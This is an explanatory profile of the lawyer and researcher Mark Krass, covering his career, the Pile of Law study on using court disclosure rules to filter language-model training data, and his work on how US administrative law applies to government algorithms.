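# Mark Krass: Career and Research on Law and Artificial Intelligence

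## Who is Mark Krass, and what has his career been?

Mark S. Krass is a lawyer and political scientist who trained at Stanford University and then went to work for the federal government in Washington. He writes about elections, artificial intelligence and administrative law (the law on what government agencies may do, and how). AI researchers know him mostly for *Pile of Law* (2022), which he and the computer scientist Peter Henderson wrote as joint first authors with five Stanford colleagues. The paper proposes that AI developers could learn from the law which text to withhold from their systems.

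These systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns the patterns of writing by guessing missing or upcoming words a huge number of times, with a small adjustment to its internal numbers after each guess. In the first stage, called pretraining, it works through a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody reads all of that text beforehand. If it contains someone's home address or a string of slurs, the model may later reproduce them, so developers usually run software first to remove or mask the worst material, a step called data filtering. Developers must decide what to filter, and courts have long experience with a similar question because they decide what to disclose about the people who appear before them. "We wondered, why not import those standards into the machine learning environment?" Krass told Stanford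 Law School in 2022.

Machine learning is only part of Krass's work. On his website, he lists his interests as elections law, administrative law, federalism, and AI and law, and says they share a concern for "representation in government and quality in adjudication."

In some of his research, all of it with co-authors, Krass examines how far presidents and members of Congress can influence agency adjudication, in which executive branch officials, rather than courts, decide individual cases. Much adjudication in the United States happens this way, including decisions about who gets a disability benefit or may stay in the country. One body Krass has studied is the Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the Department of Veterans Affairs. A veteran seeking compensation for, say, a hearing injury from military service first gets a decision from the department's regional staff. If they refuse the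 claim, the veteran can appeal to the Board, where a judge who also works for the department considers it afresh. The veteran can go to court only after the Board has ruled. The arrangement is slightly odd because the judges ought to decide each case on its merits while answering to the same branch of government whose refusals they review.

### Harvard, Toronto and law school

Krass graduated summa cum laude from Harvard College in 2014 with a degree in Social Studies, an interdisciplinary program in social theory, politics and history. According to his CV, he then held two short jobs in Toronto, as a program analyst in the Digital Health Branch of Ontario's Ministry of Health in 2015 and as an analyst at Teach For Canada, a nonprofit that recruits teachers for northern First Nations communities, in the spring of 2016. He later wrote about medical AI and sat on a technical panel for a Centers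 for Disease Control project on physical-activity data, though his year at the health ministry is probably too little evidence that this work grew out of that job.

Krass was at Stanford Law School by 2018, when he co-led a student trip to do legal aid work in Buffalo and Bath, New York. Over the next academic year he helped run a research service for a student group that supports immigrants' rights. He received his law degree (J.D.) in 2021, after at least four years instead of the usual three, presumably because he was also doing doctoral work in political science.

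Krass's law school record is typical of someone headed for appellate courts or a law faculty. He was a senior articles editor for Volume 71 of the *Stanford Law Review*. Students run most American law journals, and articles editors help choose which manuscripts by professors and practitioners to publish, so the job gives them early experience in evaluating legal scholarship. He was also on the team that won Stanford's moot court competition, and he won class prizes in procedure, property and constitutional theory, as well as one for his work in the clinic that litigates before the Supreme Court.

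None of that is technical. Of the five Stanford courses he lists as teaching experience, only one (Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change, in winter 2020) is about technology. The others include Political Power in American Cities and The American West. He came to AI research through his adviser's lab during his doctorate.

### The dissertation and RegLab

Krass's dissertation, which he lists as "Essays on the Democratic Effects of Decentralization in the United States," is also not about AI. The US leaves much of the running of elections to states and counties, which keep the voter rolls, choose the polling places and set many of the deadlines. One can defend this as local self-government, or object that it gives local officials many chances to favor one side. Two talks Krass gave in 2021, "Evidence of Bias in Voter List Maintenance" and "The Democratic Failures of Decentralization,"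 suggest he was leaning toward the objection.

His adviser was Daniel Ho, a professor of law and political science at Stanford. The other committee members were Bernadette Meyler, who studies constitutional law and legal history; Jonathan Rodden, a political scientist who studies federalism and the geography of voting; and Nathaniel Persily, who studies election law. Three of the four were law professors, which is unusual for a political science dissertation.

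Krass pursued the same interests in the article he published alone, *Debunking the Nondelegation Doctrine for State Regulation of Federal Elections* (2022). The article argues against the claim, made by some politicians and judges after the 2020 election, that state legislatures may not hand their power over federal election rules to governors and election officials. An earlier version won Stanford's Law & History Prize in 2021.

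Krass became a graduate fellow at the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which Ho directs. Engineers, data scientists, social scientists and lawyers work together at the lab, and its *About* page describes the aim as bringing machine learning and causal inference (statistical methods for telling causes from correlations) into the public sector. In practice, the lab finds an agency with a problem, gets access to its data, builds something and then measures whether it helped.

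Taxes are the best-known case. Americans underpay their taxes by nearly $500 billion a year, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab)*. RegLab worked on better ways to detect evasion and on a way to measure whether audits fall more heavily on some demographic groups. Two of its researchers, Hadi Elzayn and Evelyn Smith, identified racial disparities in how the Internal Revenue Service picked people to audit. The agency then committed to overhauling its audits of a tax credit that about 31 million people claim. The lab has also worked on late unemployment payments and has tried using satellite images to spot water pollution violations.

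That account comes from one of RegLab's funders, Stanford Impact Labs, a university initiative that supports social scientists who work with outside partners. Still, the lab's work has had effects that outsiders can check. According to RegLab's *News* page for December 2023, a study of veterans' benefits led by another member, Sandy Handan-Nader, prompted an inquiry by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and then a congressional hearing. In November 2026, the lab announced research tracking the rise of AI-written text in four state court systems.

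The funder, Stanford Impact Labs, lists Krass as a 2020 PhD Fellow on its *Mark Krass* page, with RegLab as his lab.

It is easy to see why RegLab would attract a law student interested in agencies. It already had people who trained language models on legal text, and lawyers nearby who could tell them what the text meant. That helps explain how someone with Krass's training became joint first author of a machine learning paper.

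### The people he worked with

Ho is Krass's most frequent co-author. Ho co-wrote four of the six articles that Krass lists as publications, on subjects as different as Covid-19 and the supervisors of immigration judges. Ho still directs RegLab, and in November 2026 commented publicly on California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Peter Henderson is Krass's most important collaborator on AI. Unlike Krass, he started in computer science and came to law later. According to Rouse's profile for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Henderson worked as a software engineer on Alexa and at Amazon Web Services, took a master's degree at McGill University, and began his Stanford doctorate on core machine learning. He added a law degree because of an interest in civil rights. He also spent time inside the Internal Revenue Service, watching how its staff used machine learning to choose audits.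 Henderson is now an assistant professor at Princeton, with a joint appointment in computer science and public affairs, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Peter Henderson* page.

Henderson and Krass first published together in April 2020, in a short piece with Ho on how health departments could use government data to direct Covid-19 investigations towards vulnerable people. A paper on how US law would treat AI for Covid-19 followed in 2021, then *Pile of Law*, then an article by just the two of them on how agencies' algorithms fit into administrative law. Both men went to law school, and they marked their contributions to *Pile of Law* as equal, so Henderson did not necessarily handle the code and Krass the law.

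Two younger members of that team have since made careers in the same territory. Neel Guha joined Columbia Law School as an associate professor in 2026, with a Stanford law degree and a nearly finished doctorate in computer science. Guha had also been a senior articles editor of the *Stanford Law Review*, four volumes after Krass, and went on to lead LegalBench, a widely used set of tests for legal reasoning in language models. Lucia Zheng is still at Stanford, studying for a law degree and a computer science doctorate together. In Lucia Zheng's *About Me* page she names Ho and Henderson among her advisers, so one of Krass's co-authors is now supervising another. Her work at the lab, per RegLab's *Lucia Zheng* profile, is on language tools for mass adjudication, meaning systems like the veterans' board that decide cases in very large numbers. (Anyone looking up *Pile of Law* from Krass's CV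 should know that it misprints her surname as "Zhang.")

Guha and Zheng had also led a 2021 study, with Henderson, Ho and another colleague, on when pretraining a language model on legal text is worthwhile. The group therefore had some experience with collections of legal text before Krass and Henderson began asking what they could learn from the law itself about filtering such data.

### The clerkship and the Justice Department

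From August 2022 to August 2023, Krass clerked for Judge Patricia Millett of the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Clerks are recent law graduates who spend a year or so researching cases and helping a judge draft opinions. The D.C. Circuit hears many of the major challenges to federal agencies' decisions, which makes it one of the best places in the country to see administrative law in practice. His two best-known pieces were published during the clerkship, the elections article in September 2022 and *Pile of Law* a few months later, but he had done the work for them at Stanford.

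In October 2023, Krass moved to the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel as an attorney-adviser. This small office gives legal advice to the President and every executive agency, and comments on whether pending bills are constitutional. Requests for advice tend to involve especially complex questions or ones on which two agencies disagree, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* page. Much of the office's advice stays confidential, and the opinions it does publish appear under the names of its senior officials. A staff lawyer's contribution is therefore nearly impossible to trace, and outsiders cannot tell whether Krass has worked on AI there. He states on his website that the views there are his alone.

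(He is not the only Krass to have worked in that office. Caroline Krass, whose biography appears on a U.S. Department of War website, once led it as Acting Assistant Attorney General and became general counsel of the Central Intelligence Agency in 2014. She is a different person.)

Krass probably does not have a doctorate, or at least did not when he last described his status. A 2022 Stanford Law School notice lists him as "JD '21 (PhD '23)." The notice describes *Pile of Law* as forthcoming at a conference held at the end of 2022, so "'23" must have been the year he expected to finish. That September, the author's note to *Debunking the Nondelegation Doctrine for State Regulation of Federal Elections* still listed him as a Ph.D. candidate. On his website, Krass describes himself as a candidate on leave while serving at the Justice Department, a job he started in October 2023. His CV is consistent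 with this. No later source shows him completing the degree.

Neither the website nor the CV is dated. The CV must be later than October 2023, because it includes the Justice Department job, and is unlikely to be later than 2024, because Krass lists an article as forthcoming that year. His description of the job as running to the "present" is therefore about two years old or more. Public sources show no later post. The administration changed in January 2025, and it is unknown whether he stayed at the Office of Legal Counsel, returned to Stanford or went elsewhere.

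## What did the Pile of Law study propose and find?

Publishing a court decision in full lets outsiders check the judge's work, but it can also expose a child or a torture victim. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) argue that AI developers face a similar trade-off when they filter pretraining text, and that most have improvised their approach.

The team compared the published accounts of five well-known models and datasets, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. None of the five had a filter for potentially sensitive information, such as a date of birth or an account number, whose release could violate a person's privacy interests. To deal with abusive text, one developer used a list of banned words, another relied on Google's SafeSearch, and a third dropped whole sources. The other two did nothing.

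Krass and his co-authors propose that developers adopt the courts' standards as a minimum and filter more where they have a reason to. They do not think legal rules are the best possible ones. They favor them because judges, legislators and officials worked them out in public, where others could object, which is not true of word lists.

### The dataset

The team collected about 256GB of English-language legal and government text, roughly 10 million documents from 35 sources. The sources include the world's constitutions, the letters of the American founders, credit card agreements and two Reddit forums on legal questions.

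By volume the collection is much less varied. CourtListener, a free online archive of US court records, supplied 79.05GB of judges' opinions and 69.51GB of docket entries and filings. That makes 148.56GB, or 58% of the total. Business contracts add about 22%, and decisions of the Board of Veterans' Appeals about 7%. (The memos of the Office of Legal Counsel, where Krass later worked, come to less than 50MB.)

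One purpose of the dataset was to train legal AI. The team trained its own version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, on about 30GB of the text. The results are now only of historical interest. On a test about the holdings of court cases, the team's model scored 75.0, compared with 71.3 for an ordinary BERT and 78.5 for a model trained only on case law. Training was unstable, and the team suspected it had stopped too early.

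The study's other purpose, learning how officials filter legal data, has lasted better. Officials had already filtered each source under their own rules before the team collected it. If one agency publishes a kind of detail that another omits, software might be able to learn the rule from the difference.

### What courts keep private

Henderson and colleagues compared the rules of US federal courts and agencies with those of German, Chinese and Canadian courts. Nearly all protect the identities of minors, and none normally publishes financial account numbers, dates of birth or identity numbers such as Social Security numbers. The researchers think developers should almost always remove these details, and fairly simple software can find many of them.

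Countries differ on whether court records should name people. US courts name both sides in an ordinary civil case, and federal courts almost never take a criminal case off the public record. German judgments omit all identifying information. Germany also seals nearly all criminal records after a set time, and its courts have fined people for publicizing a conviction after that. The authors advise developers to start from the rules of the country whose values they share, and to treat the US rules as the minimum because they are the most open.

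Even the US rules have exceptions. A court may allow pseudonymity, in which initials or a stand-in such as "Jane Doe" replace a person's name in a public document. Courts generally do so for people who allege a sexual assault. Federal courts also bar parties from filing a full date of birth, even if the date is already public elsewhere. That rule is directly relevant to pretraining because a developer might assume that anything on an open web page is fair to use.

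### Learning when to hide a name

The main privacy experiment used decisions from the Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department body that publishes some of its decisions as precedents. The decisions name some applicants and identify others by initials, as in "Matter of A-B-C-". The researchers split the decisions into paragraphs, masked words such as "respondent" that referred to the applicant, and trained a small language model to predict from the remaining text whether the board had used initials. The model reached an F1 score of about 80% on paragraphs held back from training.

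F1 combines precision, the share of paragraphs marked "initials" that really came from cases with initials, and recall, the share of all such paragraphs that the model caught. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so 90% precision and 72% recall give 80%. Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) reported the model's F1 of 80% as being right 80% of the time, which is a different measure. The score may also be less impressive than it sounds. If two thirds of the paragraphs came from cases with initials, a program that always answered "initials" would also score 80%, and the Pile of Law paper gives no such baseline.

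A follow-up test gave better evidence that the model had learned something like a rule. The researchers took short biographies, without names or pronouns, from an unrelated dataset. To each they added an opening sentence describing the person as an asylum seeker or refugee, a torture victim, or someone who had committed a violent or nonviolent crime. Mentions of asylum or torture made the model more likely to recommend a pseudonym, and mentions of crime made it less likely. Although the model was trained only on the board's decisions, this pattern resembles federal regulations, which restrict disclosure of asylum claims but allow it where a criminal proceeding is involved.

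The method may not work outside immigration law. The words that best predicted the use of initials included "killings," but also "money" and "share," which would not predict initials on an ordinary web page. In the board's decisions, every mention of money concerned extortion threats against asylum seekers, and "share" came from a legal test about groups whose members share a trait they cannot change. The training material was also limited to about 2,200 immigration decisions, roughly 0.01% of the whole collection. According to Stanford HAI, the team hoped to find out next whether a model could pseudonymize asylum seekers across the entire internet.

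For lawsuits in general, the team gathered about 500 paragraphs from court opinions that contained "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe." They made 100 copies of each sentence with ordinary names, drawn at the frequencies in the 1990 census, and measured the probability a language model assigned to each version. The BERT model trained on the Pile of Law scored "Jane Doe" about 3 points higher in log probability than an ordinary BERT did. It also had a slight bias towards "Jane Doe" in biographies where the name did not belong, but the gap remained after the team corrected for this bias.

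This result is hard to interpret because the biographies were not legal text. The model may have learned only that court opinions often use the name "Jane Doe", not which plaintiffs need protection. Comparing against court paragraphs that print a real name would have been a stricter test.

The team also compared the veterans' board with a Labor Department board that hears workers' injury claims, since both judge how badly someone is hurt. Software for stripping identifying details from medical records flagged something in virtually every decision, usually dates and the names of medical facilities. But it found a physician's name in about 26% of the Labor Department's decisions and only 0.36% of the veterans' decisions. The team attributes this difference to physician fraud being more common in workers' compensation, which gives the public more reason to know who the doctors are.

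That may be right, but they did not test it, and a difference in house style could produce the same numbers. Some of the "legal norms" in the dataset are agency habits. For example, the Labor Department has avoided naming claimants in its online decisions since August 2006, and it acknowledges in its policy statement that no law requires this.

### Toxicity filters and the Supreme Court

A toxicity filter is software that scores how likely a passage is to be abusive or offensive. Professional rules forbid American judges and lawyers from using racial slurs, but judges commonly quote slurs that are part of the evidence. A filter that followed the courts' practice would have to distinguish between using a slur and quoting one.

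Henderson and colleagues ran four filters on Supreme Court opinions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement on individual sentences was very low, though higher for recent opinions than for old ones. Archaic language explains part of this. But the share of civil rights sentences rated toxic also jumped between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was striking down segregation laws and presumably quoting them.

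Here are the scores for three sentences, where 1 is the most toxic:

| Sentence from the opinion | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), denying citizenship to descendants of enslaved Africans | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), quoting a ban on interracial marriage | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), on why the majority needs no protection from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

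A developer who used Detoxify to delete everything scoring above 0.5 would remove the *Loving* sentence, which scores 0.60, even though the Court quoted the ban in order to strike it down. The *Dred Scott* sentence would remain because it scores only 0.26, although it is the Court's own ruling in what the paper calls "the most notoriously racist decision in U.S. history." No cut-off on any of the four filters would remove *Dred Scott* and keep *Loving*, because *Loving* scores higher on all of them.

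(These are single sentences. The full *Dred Scott* opinion is very long and probably contains something that scores above 0.5, so a developer who drops a whole document for one bad sentence would likely lose both cases.)

The length of the text also affects Toxigen's scores. The researchers took the 5,000 sentences it rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The scores fell by 0.55 to 0.57 on a scale of 0 to 1. Some of that drop is legitimate, because context can show that a sentence is a quotation. Some is also expected because the sentences were chosen for their high scores, and almost any change will lower an extreme score. But a passage from *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) that describes Chinese people as a race too different to become citizens fell from 0.78 to 0.03. A developer who scores whole pages could let a lot of open racism through.

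### Are court rules the right rules?

One objection is that the law has often been unjust, as in *Dred Scott*. *Pile of Law* concedes this and offers legal rules only as a minimum.

The reply works well for privacy, because a developer who wants to be more careful can hide more. It works less well for toxicity. Stanford HAI noted that common filters already go well beyond court standards, and much of the trouble is that they delete too much. A minimum standard doesn't prevent that, so developers would also need the law to set a maximum for filtering. The paper comes close to offering one when it suggests that models should sometimes portray toxic behavior explicitly, as courts do.

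Differences between countries also cause a problem. Web text includes information about people from many countries, so a developer who adopts the US minimum may train on the sealed conviction of someone in Germany. Telling developers to pick the country that matches their values returns some of the discretion the paper criticizes, although others can at least criticize the choice of a developer who names a country's rules.

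A deeper problem is that courts wrote these rules for publishing documents, not for training models. A litigant knows that the case will be public and can ask the judge for a pseudonym, and the paper defends releasing its data on these grounds. Someone whose address ended up on a web forum had no such notice and could not ask a judge to hide it. The paper suggests letting people ask for their information to be removed from the training data, but that does little for them once a model has learned from it.

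Models also process text differently from people. Many models in 2022 could process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a quoted slur and its immediate surroundings could fill most of a model's input, and the model would learn the slur as ordinary speech. Henderson and colleagues accepted this as a reason to be stricter than judges, but they expected that reason to weaken as models processed longer passages, which current models do.

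The authors also acknowledge that the collection is mostly American, partly because of their own expertise and partly because of licensing (the main archive of British and Irish judgments forbids storing copies). They describe the experiments as demonstrations meant to set a research agenda, and expect the learned filters to need more work before anyone uses them on very different text.

The researchers also left their own data mostly unfiltered. They checked for Social Security numbers, set up a way to request removals, and dropped Reddit posts with profanity, using one of the same filters that had done poorly on Supreme Court text. They had a good reason to stop there. Automatic masking would remove the names of both the case and the judge from "In Brown, Justice Warren wrote", and the context-aware filter that could have avoided this did not exist yet.

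### How others have used it

The blog post *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI* discussed the paper soon after its release. The post's author wants AI systems that learn legal rules and follow them, and found the experiments encouraging. But the post describes them as showing only "a very weak form of legal rule-learning," because the models learn statistical trends in legal text and do not analyze whether an action is lawful. That seems a fair reading of the immigration result.

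*MultiLegalPile* (2023), which Ho co-wrote, presents a 689GB multilingual legal collection that includes the Pile of Law unaltered. At 292GB, the Pile of Law was the largest of the collection's four parts.

The Pile of Law's license allows only non-commercial use, and anyone who adapts the dataset must share the result on the same terms. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, write that such terms "prevent their use in practice," and they exclude all material under such licenses from their own collection of 132 million documents. They were presenting a rival dataset, and *MultiLegalPile* shows that researchers could use the Pile of Law. But their objection is reasonable for commercial developers, whom the Pile of Law paper most needed to persuade. These developers can still copy the legal rules, or collect the court opinions from the original sources, since most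 of the underlying text is in the public domain.

The toxicity findings have held up. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four pretraining filters and three "guardrail" models, which screen chatbot prompts and responses. Two of the guardrails agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but neither agreed much with the third. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged. There were only two annotators, and the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for typical web text could be lower. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a blocklist of sexual terms caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The filters also missed private information, which none of them was designed to find.

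Newer methods try to use context instead of word lists. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports that a harm filter gained 2 points of F1 when its context doubled from 512 to 1,024 tokens. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a language model to score text for safety, and adds versions of harmful passages rewritten to explain the harm and preserve historical facts. Such rewriting could suit a case like *Loving* better than deletion.

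*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small free model that marks names, addresses, account numbers and similar details, and lists preparing training data among its uses. The model relies heavily on context. It caught 89% of private dates when an explanatory phrase came just before the date, and 22% when the date stood alone. It also does worse when the phrase is further away.

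De Bourcy and colleagues ran one test that bears on the Pile of Law's central hope. On a set of synthetic legal and medical questions, only details about the person asking counted as private, a policy the model had not learned. Its F1 score was 54.5%, which rose to 96.2% after further training on a tenth of the examples. So a model can learn an institution's particular privacy policy from labeled examples, at least when the policy is simple. OpenAI also has an internal version that separates private addresses from public ones, such as an official residence. This is similar to the distinction between officials and vulnerable people that the 2022 paper proposed for filters. None of this is based on court rules, and de Bourcy and colleagues warn against treating the filter as a legal determination.

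*PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) uses real court cases and privacy policies to test whether language models can tell permitted disclosures from prohibited ones. It tests models after training and does not filter their training data.

*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method from October 2026 that conflicts with one of the court rules. The method treats information already in public datasets as not private, but US federal courts keep full dates of birth out of their filings even when they are already on many websites. Under the method, a new model does not learn to predict passages of training text to which an existing public model assigns very low probability. In one experiment with synthetic code, an attacker who knew roughly the first three quarters of a private value could recover 66.3% of the values without masking and 2.3% with the strongest masking.

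## What has Krass written about how US law applies to AI?

In *Pile of Law*, Krass and his co-authors used the law as a guide for building AI. Most of his other writing on AI is about the laws a government must follow when it uses AI, and that work began with the pandemic.

Krass's CV lists his April 2020 piece with Henderson and Ho as *Prioritizing Public Health Resources for COVID-19 Investigations*, published on the Health Affairs Blog. The government data they meant were administrative data, which agencies already keep for other purposes. Ho's lab, Stanford RegLab, continued to work on the subject and lists a 2021 paper on language matching in contact tracing and a 2023 randomized trial that combined disease investigation with social services.

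People rarely expect a health department to use their records to predict who will fall ill. Within a year, the three authors had begun to examine whether the law allows this use.

### Covid-19 risk scores

In March 2021, the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published *How US law will evaluate artificial intelligence for covid-19*, by Krass, Henderson, Michelle Mello, David Studdert and Ho. Mello and Studdert are Stanford professors who work on health law. The article is about governments that use AI to predict a person's risk from Covid-19. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, was using individual risk scores to allocate medical resources to patients, and prisons had tried to detect symptoms by processing inmates' phone calls. Tools to detect infection from a person's voice were in development.

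Krass and colleagues focus on privacy and discrimination. They argue that a government may violate someone's privacy rights when it takes more personal information than its purpose justifies, but not merely by learning something intimate. Even HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, allows the release of medical information to prevent an imminent risk to public health.

US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking policy that harms a protected group more than others. Disparate impact claims are available only where a statute provides for them, as in employment, housing and federally funded healthcare institutions. A hospital that takes federal money could therefore face a claim over a risk score even if nobody there meant to discriminate,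 and it would have to show that it needed the score.

Courts review some claims more strictly than others. They apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to racial disparate treatment by a government. Krass and colleagues describe this test as requiring an important interest, which is easy to show in a pandemic, and a policy well tailored to it. Courts usually say "compelling" and "narrowly tailored," so the actual test is harder to meet than this paraphrase suggests. Review is more lenient under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets the default procedures for federal agencies. Under the act, courts can strike down agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious." A health agency would have to explain its model and provide the evidence it had considered.

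The authors argue that in nearly all of these cases, a court will want to know how well the tool works and how much it burdens people. It may also ask whether something less intrusive would have worked.

More than 100 US hospitals adopted a score for identifying which Covid-19 patients needed a rapid response before researchers found that it had "limited value to guide clinical decision-making" for most patients. Judges and policymakers are badly placed to catch such failures, because even experts struggle to reproduce published machine learning results.

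The burdens are hard to reduce because easing one can worsen another. Early evidence suggested that Black and white patients faced different risks from the disease. A model that excluded race could still produce scores that correlated with it, and using those scores to decide who may return to work could create a disparate impact. Including race invites a disparate treatment claim. Adding more social and economic data might make race unnecessary, but the government would then hold more private information about everyone.

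Krass and colleagues are similarly cautious about differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out one person's details from them. Policymakers can choose how much any individual's data may influence the result. A stricter limit gives more privacy but usually reduces accuracy, and the loss can be worse for minority groups. The technique also does little to protect the privacy of a patient whose risk a tool predicts, because the tool still needs that patient's records.

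The article's advice, mainly for governments, is to release code and data as far as privacy allows and to have someone other than the developer test each model, including on different demographic groups. It recommends following the example of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lets any developer submit facial recognition software for the same tests of accuracy and bias.

Under their plan, companies hoping to supply a risk score to Veterans Affairs would send their models to an independent tester. The tester would run the models on data held back for testing, and could check how much each one relied on invasive information. Trials in real use would follow, because a model that predicts well may still not help the staff using it.

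The article calls evidence of good performance an essential precondition for lawful use. This is sensible, but it conflicts somewhat with the article's warning that failing to use an effective tool in a pandemic can itself harm people, for example by keeping them at home longer. Testing takes time, and in early 2020 a government could have had to choose between an untested tool and none. The article's rule seems to favor none, which is easy enough to defend given the hospital score.

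Krass was also one of more than 100 authors of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford report from August 2021. Foundation models are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Because the report has so many authors, readers can't infer Krass's personal views from it.

### When is an algorithm a rule?

In *Algorithmic Rulemaking vs. Algorithmic Guidance*, Henderson and Krass (2024) turn from health to government in general and ask how far the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) will regulate the algorithms that government is adopting. The answer depends heavily on two legal categories, rulemaking and guidance. (Krass's CV gives the title as "Algorithmic Rules and Algorithmic Guidance" and lists the paper as forthcoming in volume 37 of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2024.)

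A legislative rule has the force of law. Before adopting one, an agency must normally publish a proposal, let the public comment, and explain its final decision in a statement that answers the significant comments. Guidance is a statement of policy or interpretation that is not supposed to be binding, and an agency can issue it without this process. As Haim (2024) points out in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, an agency that can call its algorithm guidance need not publish any documentation and can make changes without a laborious procedure.

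The usual test for telling guidance from a legislative rule predates AI and comes from the courts, not from Henderson and Krass. It depends on how much choice the agency leaves open. For example, an unemployment office might use a model to score claims for likely fraud. If staff see the score and decide for themselves, the model looks like guidance. If they must deny every claim that scores above 80, the cut-off looks like a legislative rule, because it settles cases before anyone has read them. A court could then set the cut-off aside if the office had skipped public comment.

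Many real tools probably fall in between. Staff may be officially free to disagree with a score, but have to write a justification each time for a manager who counts the disagreements. The data scientist Eli Talbert (2026) writes in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that courts look at the practical effect as well as the official wording. But federal law exempts rules about an agency's organization and procedure from public comment, so the office could reply that its software only organizes the work.

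Haim thinks it is unclear what makes an algorithm binding, and on whom. A score might leave an official no choice even though the applicant can still appeal. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a student work from Yale Law School, suggests one way to decide whether guidance in general is binding. Courts would consider whether the agency could have acted without the guidance, how far the agency can indirectly bind outsiders, who the audience is, and what internal procedures the agency has for contesting it.

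Talbert's main example of a subtle constraint is eCAT, a program that disability examiners must use for Social Security claims. It takes them through five steps and generates the official explanation that a court may later read. The Social Security Administration once changed the program, without amending the regulation, to stop examiners from inadvertently basing a decision on one medical-vocational rule. Talbert worries that when software blocks a lawful line of reasoning, the court has no way to notice that it is missing.

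eCAT is not a very strong case for public comment, though, because preventing a mistake is different from removing a lawful choice. Talbert accepts that a change to an immigration tool is a stronger case.

### The risk tool that stopped recommending release

The evidence on that change comes from David Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025). Hausman has worked with Krass on executive control of agency judges, but he wrote this study alone.

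US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk-assessment tool when its officers decide whether to detain someone. Until 2017 the tool could recommend detention, recommend release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release recommendation. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

Hausman relies on the suddenness of the change to the tool because immigration enforcement also changed in other ways in 2017, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. A gradual hardening of officers' attitudes would be unlikely to produce a sharp drop at that moment.

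The case for calling the change a legislative rule starts with its reach. ICE removed an option from every case at once, before any officer had looked at the facts, and many people lost their liberty as a result. Talbert makes roughly this argument and thinks the change may have required public notice.

ICE could answer that the tool only makes recommendations. Officers still released people in about one decision in twenty, which a binding ban would have prevented. The agency could add that guidance is meant to tell its own staff how to use their discretion.

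The halving of releases doesn't settle the matter, because guidance may persuade people, and officers may simply have trusted the tool. Stronger evidence is that, after the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation. That makes the new policy look less like advice, but it still isn't a prohibition, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

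If the change was a rule, ICE should have announced it, taken comments from groups such as immigration lawyers, and answered the serious ones. ICE could then have made the change despite objections, since an agency must give its reasons but does not need the public's approval. The same procedure would also slow a later administration that wanted to restore the release recommendation.

Agencies also can't put every software update through public comment. Talbert would exempt minor changes to an interface or a threshold, and require comment only for changes that substantially limit officials' reasoning or significantly affect outcomes. That test is workable for a blunt change like deleting an option, but harder to apply to a model that developers retrain every few months, because nobody may know how much the outcomes will shift until the new version is in use.

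### What can a court check?

Ho had worked on these problems before Krass and Henderson wrote their article. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) argue that scholars had focused too narrowly on constitutional law, and that administrative law would do more to shape how agencies use algorithms. They doubt that its existing forms are adequate, either for checking a tool before an agency adopts it or for reviewing it afterwards in court.

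Their remedy is benchmarking, in which an agency reserves a random set of cases for people to decide without the machine. An agency with 10,000 claims might reserve 500, then compare their outcomes with the rest. A large gap would give the agency, a court or the public something definite to investigate.

Benchmarking would not expose a bias that the staff and the model share, as they may when the model has learned from the staff's past decisions. But it could help with the problem of rules and guidance. If ICE officers had decided a random set of cases without seeing any recommendation, the difference in release rates between those cases and the rest would have measured how strongly the tool influenced officers' decisions.

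*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, starts a step later than Henderson and Krass, with an agency already using machine learning to make a rule, and examines whether the rule would survive "arbitrary and capricious" review. In one hypothetical, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a model that predicts serious side effects in children from drugs with a certain combination of features. Nobody knows why the combination would be dangerous, and past data do not confirm that it is, but the model has done well in tests. The FDA then requires extra testing for every drug with that combination.

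The note concludes that the agency could probably satisfy a court by explaining how it designed, trained and tested the model. A judge would learn much less from that than from an ordinary explanation. In a real case about a model of the beluga whale population in Alaska's Cook Inlet, the court could discuss assumptions about growth rates and killer whales, but with a machine learning model, the lawyers might end up arguing about optimization algorithms.

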